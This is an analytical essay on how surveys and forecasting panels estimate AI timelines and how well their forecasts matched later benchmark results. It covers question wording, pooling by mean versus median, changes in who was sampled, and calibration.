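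The third step, pooling the experts' answers, matters more. Suppose three experts give HLMI chances of 90%, 10% and 2% by 2050, and chances of 100%, 95% and 30% by 2120. Between those years the mean rises from 34% to 75%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. Pooling by the median produces a steeper curve than pooling by the mean, lower at first and higher later, so the group looks more certain about the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he compared.

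Neither method works well for full automation of labor (FAOL). The probabilities people gave for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled figure in the middle reflects almost no one's answer.

Adamczewski's boldest change is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool them with equal weight. Using the median, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. With the original method, the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843. His 80% year is earlier than both originals only because he switched to the median.

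Adamczewski had a practical reason for combining the questions. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. This small sample suggests that readers have mostly heard the earlier date. Using the combined date of 2073 as the headline would correct for that, but the combined date depends on an arbitrary choice of equal weights. It also hides the disagreement between answers to the two questions, which is one of the survey's most informative results. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

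His advice to publish the range of opinion is easier to accept. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Some of that range comes from differences in the wording each person received, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

### Reading "if it happens" as "when it happens"

Readers can also change the question after experts have answered it, by ignoring a condition it contained. In Wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in spring 2026, experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely, so the median year without that assumption must be later.

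If the condition has an 80% chance of being met, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (50% divided by 80%) for the overall chance to reach 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, gives a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If that chance rises at a roughly steady rate between those years, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Treating the conditional date of 2050 as unconditional therefore moves the experts' date about seven years earlier.

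The result is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. An example with three imaginary panelists shows the problem.

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and they multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 27%. It would have been 40% if the panelists who were surest of AGI had also expected it soonest, and the least sure had expected it last. Some other pairings would make it higher. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

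The institute's announcement defines AGI more strictly than the question does. The question asks about outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the announcement describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, because the institute wants forecasts it can score later and people may never settle whether AGI has arrived. An earlier LEAP question from 2025 used a similar approach and caused a dispute.

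Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each description as the best match at that point. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that a share of votes is not a probability. In a longer post there, *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal added that a footnote in the report described a third quantity, the probability that the panel would choose the rapid scenario. Even someone who reasons perfectly could give very different values for the three.

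In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to do so if it isn't. Because the institute scores answers by squared error, their best forecast of the vote share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If it used absolute error, the best forecast would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is a separate quantity. If the panelist puts it at 90% after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, it comes to 36% overall.

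Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. The 23% is probably a mixture of probabilities and vote shares, and nobody can now tell how much of each.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It still defended the question. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what their peers will conclude, and lets researchers reward accuracy. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. Someone who trusts the panel completely and gives rapid progress a 50% chance may write the same figure as someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. It would be better to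 ask for the probability directly and then add a scoreable question about the panel. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario, the lowest option, was ambitious, which the correction does not address. That scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Such an ambitious lowest option may have made faster progress seem more normal than it would have if the institute had asked about each scenario separately.

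### Which comparisons over time remain valid

Nearly all of the 74-year difference between the 2023 date for FAOL (2116) and the December 2024 date for HLMI (2042) comes from the wording, so comparing them doesn't show how far experts moved in those 14 months. Comparing either date with LEAP's 2050 would be no better, because the definition, the condition and the people asked are all different.

Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are much safer because its questions have stayed almost identical since 2016. Wording alone therefore can't explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The survey expanded from two conferences to six publication venues between those rounds, but Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Some reports give the 2022 date as 2059 and others as 2060 because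 the researchers later changed their code and data cleaning.

The effect of the question format doesn't cancel out completely between survey rounds, because it works more like a multiplier than a fixed number of years. If every respondent in 2023 had decided that HLMI was twice as close, the estimate would have fallen by 8.5 years in the year format (from 17 to 8.5) and by 17 years in the probability format (from 34 to 17). The direction of a shift is therefore more trustworthy than its size in years.

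LEAP's 23% is a poor baseline for later surveys. If the institute repeats the question, panelists who have heard about the dispute may read it more carefully, and the average could move without anyone changing their mind about AI. The panel's question about AI's impact on society by 2040 allows a better comparison because many of the same people answered it in both 2025 and 2026.

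## Whether experts' answers change as AI advances

Between 2016 and 2024, AI researchers' median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. A different group of researchers answered each time, so the surveys show that opinion in the field shifted, but not whether individual researchers changed their minds. Two studies, one in 2019 and one in 2026, surveyed the same people more than once and found changes that were much smaller or less certain.

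### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in all four of its surveys. Portfolio gives the year by which each survey's respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Researchers answered in | Respondents | Where they had published | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | Two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
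| June to August 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Six venues | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same six | 2042 | 18 |

(The drop between 2022 and 2023 is 12 years in this table and 13 in Grace and colleagues' paper, which uses the recalculated 2022 date of 2060.)

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only two years earlier, although OpenAI released GPT-3 during that time. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because the forecast had gone from 45 years away to 37. Both descriptions are correct, because a forecast date that stays the same as time passes implies a higher yearly chance of HLMI.

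The survey rounds are easier to compare if each median is roughly converted into a yearly chance of HLMI arriving. If that chance were the same every year, a median 45 years away would mean a yearly chance of about 1.5%, and the later medians would mean 1.9%, 2.8% and 3.8%. (Real forecast curves are more complicated, but the pooled 2023 curve stays close to this pattern until 2031.) Researchers were already raising the yearly chance before 2022, but much more slowly than afterwards. It rose by about a fifth in the first six years, by half in the next 14 months and by a third in the 14 months after that.

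OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the second and third surveys. 80,000 Hours concludes from the size of the drop that the success of language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

The dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) support the idea that experts' views really changed. They fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, regards the 2116 figure as meaningless except for comparison with answers to similar wording in other years. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast time until FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, and the time until HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, both cuts of 35%. In the next round, the cuts were 20% for FAOL and 25% for HLMI. Both forecasts shortened by nearly the same proportion, which would be unlikely if researchers were choosing years at random.

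The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became earlier all three times it changed, which fits with experts reacting too slowly. But a second large move in the same direction is weak evidence of this, because it would happen about half the time by chance, and AI also kept improving between the two surveys.

The series stops in December 2024. Late that month, OpenAI announced o3, a model that deliberates before it answers, which 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* describes as a large leap in capabilities. Few respondents can have taken o3 into account, and none could have known about the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The 2042 date therefore can't show whether researchers have updated their forecasts enough to reflect progress since then.

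### How much of the drop could come from different samples

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it kept the same six venues in 2024. The added venues could have affected only the drop between 2022 and 2023, but that is the largest drop in the series.

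The new venues are unlikely to explain much of the change since 2022, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences thought much like the full sample. If half of the 2023 respondents came from the original conferences and had not changed their minds since 2022, they would have given HLMI about a 37% chance by 2047, assuming the same steady yearly chance as before. For the pooled figure to reach 50%, researchers from the new venues would have had to give it 63%, which corresponds to a median of about 2040, 19 years earlier than their colleagues' median. Such a large gap is unlikely because many people in the field publish at several of these venues.

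Changes in the respondents' backgrounds can't explain the drop either. Even if AI Impacts had surveyed no one with a first degree from Asia in the earlier survey and only people with such degrees in the later one, the 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts would be too small to produce a 13-year drop.

People with short timelines may have become more willing to respond, which is harder to rule out. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. In 2024 the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and then removed several hundred people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

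A bias that stays the same from one round to the next has little effect on the trend, so bias could explain the trend only if enthusiasts became more over-represented after ChatGPT. In 2023, about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would move the pooled date only about four years later, to around 2051.

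Other known biases make the published dates too late. People who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates, but in 2023 they were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Researchers at the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress. If they now make up less of the sample, the survey has also understated how far opinion in the field has moved.

The surveyed population also changes. AI Impacts invites recent authors, so people who left research after 2016 have dropped out, and people who entered the field when AI was already succeeding have replaced them. These newcomers may always have expected HLMI sooner than the people they replaced did. This turnover takes years, so it could explain part of the 19-year shift since 2016 but not much of the 2023 drop, which took 14 months. Most of that drop probably came from researchers who changed their answers.

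### The Metaculus crowd

The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has moved much further. 80,000 Hours reports that it was 50 years away as recently as 2020, or around 2070. By about the start of 2025 it had fallen to 2031, but by February 2026 it had risen to 2033. The year by which forecasters saw a 25% chance of AGI also moved later, from 2027 to 2029.

The median rose by two years in roughly one year, but the passing of time alone would have moved it about one year later if the crowd's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI had stayed the same. The other year suggests a slight loss of confidence, even though, by Todd's reckoning, progress beat most forecasts in this period. One possible reason is that the Metaculus definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, and robotics has lagged behind other areas. Someone could have been impressed by AI's progress in coding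 and mathematics and still have moved this date later.

Nearly 2,000 people have answered the Metaculus question, and anyone can join at any time, so the forecasters behind the 2033 median may be quite different from those who forecast in 2020. Two other groups that forecast AGI using the same definition show how much this can matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a group called Samotsvety, whose members have an excellent forecasting record and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, but Samotsvety's members had also engaged with AI much more deeply. If Metaculus attracted more people like them after 2020, its median would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

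Samotsvety's 2023 forecast gave considerably earlier dates than its 2022 forecast. The group is small, and enthusiasm for AI may have influenced its forecasts, but at least one set of forecasters revised its timeline during the same period as the large drop in the AI Impacts survey.

### Researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) were the first to ask AI researchers for their timelines a second time. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of those to usable answers from 2016. Each of the 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and answer format as before, so a change of wording can't explain any difference in their answers.

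The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If the researchers had kept the same yearly chance in mind, the passing of time would have moved the date by about three years. The other 11 years would mean that they had become more doubtful about HLMI during three years of steady progress in AI.

The 49 researchers may not have changed their views. The change in their answers was not statistically significant, so random variation among so few people could easily have produced it. But a study of this size can only detect very large changes, so its result is also compatible with a moderate move in either direction. The people who replied were also somewhat unusual, in that only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply.

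For the same study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of researchers, 289 of whom gave usable HLMI forecasts. Their 50% date was 2060. The researchers recalculated the 2016 date with the same method and got 2058, so opinion appears to have been stable. However, the new survey asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 survey had asked about every task. The easier milestone should come sooner, so the nearly identical dates could hide a shift towards later forecasts. AI Impacts lists this rewording as a difficulty in using the 2019 data.

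Forecast dates in earlier surveys had also moved later. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys about human-level AI, the first from 1972, and most of the pooled dates fell between 2035 and 2050. In surveys since 2016, most fell between 2040 and 2070. The surveys used different definitions and asked different groups, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that researchers' dates were moving earlier before ChatGPT.

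Researchers did change their answers about narrower achievements. The new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. The 50% date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These shifts are more impressive because the 2019 question set a stricter condition. Researchers in 2019 estimated when someone would have achieved each milestone and made it public, whereas the 2016 respondents estimated when a well-funded laboratory could achieve it.

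So researchers moved their forecast for the bestseller 25 years earlier but did not change their forecast for HLMI. That could be reasonable, since a machine that writes novels may still be unable to fix a sink or run a hospital. Or researchers may not connect the two questions at all. In the 2019 sample, people who expected the milestones sooner did not expect HLMI significantly sooner. This supports the view that HLMI dates are too loosely held to count as beliefs, because a considered date for machines doing everything should depend partly on when they will do particular things. The evidence is limited, though, because each person gave dates for only three milestones, and random error in so few answers could hide a real connection. Epoch AI did find such a connection among its forecasters for 2025, who had chosen to make detailed predictions about AI.

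### The same question nine months apart

LEAP avoids changing samples by keeping the same participants. Each month the Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it also surveys the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* draws on 1.7 million words of these explanations.

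In its first survey wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists split their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

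The institute summarises each answer as an expected level, which it calculates by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. Someone who gives 50% to Level 7 and 50% to Level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The average expected levels for people who answered twice are as follows.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
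| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' change is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them must have changed their top choice. The most popular choice among superforecasters went from Level 7 to Level 8. The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts, from 0.36 of a level away to 0.17.

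Individual answers moved less consistently. The institute reports that 74% of the 264 participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If participants were responding to strong evidence that AI would matter more, large rises should greatly outnumber large falls. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time.

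Random error produces near-equal rises and falls because it is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. A panelist might be in a hurry, forget the earlier answer or interpret "technology of the century" a little differently the second time. If each answer has a random error with a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, even if nobody's opinion has changed. If the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, a standard deviation of about 0.6 of a level in each answer would be enough to move 26% of people's answers more than one level up or down, the same share as in the panel.

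However, some of the large falls may have been well reasoned. A panelist who watched companies struggle to use AI in 2025 could sensibly have lowered their estimate. The scale also makes large rises harder than large falls, because an estimate that starts at 9.2 can't rise by more than 0.8.

The rise in the averages is harder to attribute to chance. It was at least 0.20 of a level, while the random error in an average of 264 people's answers would be only about 0.05. Little of the rise came from the large moves, which nearly cancelled out. If they averaged 1.5 levels in each direction, they would have added only 0.06 to the overall average (15% minus 11%, times 1.5). Most of the rise therefore came from people who changed their answer by less than one level, many of whom must have moved up slightly.

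For the same reason, the 74% should not count as people who refused to update. One level is a very wide margin. A panelist could go from being certain of Level 7 to giving Level 8 a 95% chance, a change of 0.95 levels, and still be among the 74%. That panelist would have completely changed their mind about whether AI's importance will be closer to that of credit cards or electricity.

There is also no way to convert a rise of 0.20 on the impact scale into years. A panelist who moved their AGI date from 2070 to 2045 might leave their 2040 answer alone, because AGI would still arrive too late to affect it. Another might keep the same AGI date but raise their estimate of the impact after seeing how quickly people were adopting existing AI. The levels are also a ranking, so the step from 7 to 8 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10, although an average treats them as equal.

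The institute's announcement, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports an increase in expected impact rather than a change in timelines. It gives the experts' median AGI date as 2050 but includes no earlier date for comparison.

### What the averages can hide

Neither panel covers the period when timelines in surveys shortened fastest. Zhang and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2020, and the longitudinal panel began in 2025. Both therefore miss the months after ChatGPT's release, when researchers had the most obvious reason to revise their timelines and resistance to doing so would have been easiest to see.

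The AI Impacts averages can't show how individual researchers changed their forecasts, because very different patterns of individual change would produce the same drop. Every researcher might have moved HLMI about 13 years closer. Or 60% of researchers might have ignored everything that happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and still thought HLMI was 37 years away. Assuming, as before, that the yearly chance stays constant, they would give HLMI about a 36% chance of arriving within 24 years. The pooled median would still fall to 24 years if the other 40% now thought HLMI was about 14 years away. The largest shift in the survey's history could therefore have happened without most researchers changing their minds.

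## How confident forecasts fared when results came in

Checking forecasts against results can show whether experts needed to change their dates, which surveys alone cannot. Since 2021, professional forecasters, AI researchers and superforecasters have answered many questions about AI's near future that organisers can now score. Most of them expected AI to achieve high test scores, large revenues and mathematical discoveries later than it did. They sometimes expected too much progress as well. Their errors are much stronger evidence that they tended to underestimate the pace of progress than that they were overconfident.

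### Leaning the wrong way and being too sure

A forecaster's ranges can miss because they are in the wrong place or because they are too narrow. Suppose someone gives 20 ranges, each running from their 25th to their 75th percentile. If the forecaster is calibrated, about ten of the true values will fall inside the ranges, five above and five below. If ten fall inside and ten above, the ranges are wide enough but too low. If four fall inside, eight above and eight below, the ranges are not consistently too high or too low, but they are too narrow, which means the forecaster is overconfident.

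The two faults can occur together. Forecasters who are unsure how fast AI will progress should widen every range to allow for a faster pace. A long run of results above the forecast ranges therefore suggests that forecasters both misjudged the pace and were too sure of their estimate.

Median forecasts can show whether experts tend to err in one direction, but not whether their uncertainty ranges are too narrow or too wide. To test that, researchers need ranges or full probability distributions on many questions whose answers don't all depend on the same thing.

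### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted what the best AI score on each of four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that they had badly underestimated two of the first year's scores. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. Contestants expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%.

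Both scores were in the far tail of the contestants' distributions, so their ranges missed as well as their central estimates. This was partly because the website limited how wide some ranges could be. Eli Lifland, a contestant, gave a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU score without this limit, but thought his MATH range would almost certainly have missed anyway. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 for a 2026 forecast with no limit on its width, and the 2022 score was already around that forecast's 75th percentile.

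The outcome also depended partly on luck, because the 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. Had they published a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. The contestants would still have misjudged the pace, because they had not expected scores above 50% until 2025.

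Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, but they had not registered any forecasts he could check. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within his expectations. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, while Hypermind's contestants missed on MMLU again. Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but the evidence is thin because it consists of one researcher's forecasts on two benchmarks and a provisional comparison with experts in another tournament.

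In the other tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts between June and October 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

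| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures for the three tests are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, because any exact score is very unlikely. If so, the MATH score was at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast, the MMLU score at the 75th and the QuALITY score at the 57th. The experts' forecasts tended to be low, but results often fall at those percentiles even when a forecaster is calibrated.

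The superforecasters did worse. The same three scores fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of their forecasts, though a 90% range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would still have included all three. In August 2023, Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the eventual results and estimated the chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. By the institute's figures, both scores stayed just below that percentile.

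### Forecasts for 2025 and beyond

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its followers to forecast the coming year. Most of the 421 respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
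|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
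| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasters were unusually interested in AI, so their good results don't show that AI experts in general would have done as well. They guessed only about half the true revenue figure, which is more surprising because they expected very fast progress.

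Some of the Cybench forecasters made an avoidable mistake. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many people had judged by how hard the tasks looked and hadn't extrapolated the trend in scores. Others had wrongly expected companies to withhold high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny, which is an error about what companies report rather than what models can do.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts real help in making such weapons.

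Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so their ranges can be examined more closely. In the summer of 2025 they forecast the highest score any model would achieve on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by each of three dates. The table gives the median expert's answer for each percentile, as reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 2025 result comes from Epoch AI and the 2026 score from Todd.

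| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% (September 2026) |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94% (September 2026) |

The first result fell just inside the range. The other two have already gone above it, one 15 months early and the other more than four years early. Those misses are final, because a highest-ever score cannot fall. The miss for 2027 is large. If the experts' uncertainty followed a bell-shaped curve with those quartiles, they would have given only about a 4% chance to a score of 94% or more by the end of that year.

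Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the public expected much slower progress, with a median of 50% for 2030. Some experts explained their low forecasts. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", saying they only replicate patterns in language. Others thought the fastest progress was already over or that AI companies had little reason to work on mathematics.

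People close to the benchmark had been just as cautious. A mathematician who joined the project recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that when FrontierMath appeared, people felt it would be safe for years and models would not get past 5%. Models reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch AI then added a harder fourth tier and suggested, in a description quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The "decades" remark cannot be properly scored because it came without a probability.

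LEAP's forecasts of time horizons are also turning out low. In April and May 2026, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at that success rate. In November it reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success and on new, harder tasks, so that result doesn't resolve LEAP's question.

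Respondents to the same survey forecast when models would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' answer fits poorly with their forecast for 2026. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, which would take the time horizon past eight hours in autumn 2027. For the date to be 2030, progress would have to slow sharply soon after the end of 2026. Some experts may have had reasons to expect that, but a habit of assuming that fast growth is about to end would produce the same two answers. The superforecasters' two forecasts fit together better, and although they underestimated AI the most in 2022, they gave an earlier date than the experts on this question.

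### Open problems in mathematics

The forecast that missed by the most years came from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

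Even with a median of 2054, the researchers may have given an early solution some chance. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, that median would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. On that rough assumption, the solution, if it holds up, was roughly a one-in-25 surprise, which is serious but less extreme than the 28-year gap suggests.

Other groups gave higher probabilities. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), surveyed in August and September 2025, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), only 17 people gave forecasts, with about a 26% chance before 2030 and a median of December 2035. That question is stricter because it requires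 the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

The experts in LEAP disagreed so much that their scores will differ clearly once the question resolves. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance of a "yes" by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 10% will get 0.81, where lower is better.

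Many of those with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such corporate announcements, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's timing seems to have been nearly right, although the apparent solution came from OpenAI.

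Some forecasts may have been low mainly because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many panelists thought this made an award by 2027, or even 2030, almost impossible. A panelist could have expected AI to find a proof in 2026 and still have given a low probability for 2027. The forecasts therefore reflect both what experts thought about AI and how they expected the organisers to judge a proof.

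AI has also solved hundreds of less famous open problems, according to Todd, but this doesn't give forecasters a success rate to compare with their expectations, because people rarely publicise the problems AI fails to solve. Adamczewski (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that researchers have mostly not gathered such evidence under controlled conditions. Adamczewski's benchmark is an attempt to do so. It gave each of five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per problem, so future forecasts about open problems could be compared with a measured success rate.

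### Why four surprises are not a calibration test

On the four AI questions in the XPT, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would give about one chance in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would be overwhelming evidence of bad calibration.

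The multiplication is valid only if the four questions are independent, and they aren't. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, and two were about competition mathematics. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a fast trend that would produce all four results, and a 75% chance to a slow trend that would produce none. The forecaster should then give each result a 25% chance. Even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, all four unlikely results will occur together one time in four.

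Real questions fall somewhere between complete independence and this extreme. The chance of all four results can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 8.6% by the experts' forecasts and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' figure is hard to attribute to bad luck, but it comes from one question, and someone who makes enough forecasts will occasionally see a 2% event happen.

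The three FrontierMath ranges are also not independent. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of progress in 2026 would miss on both 2027 and 2030, so those two misses are little more evidence than one. MATH and MMLU scores also rise together when companies release better models. These results support the claim that forecasters tended to underestimate progress, because the errors go in the same direction across several years and different groups. They are much weaker evidence about whether the ranges were the right width.

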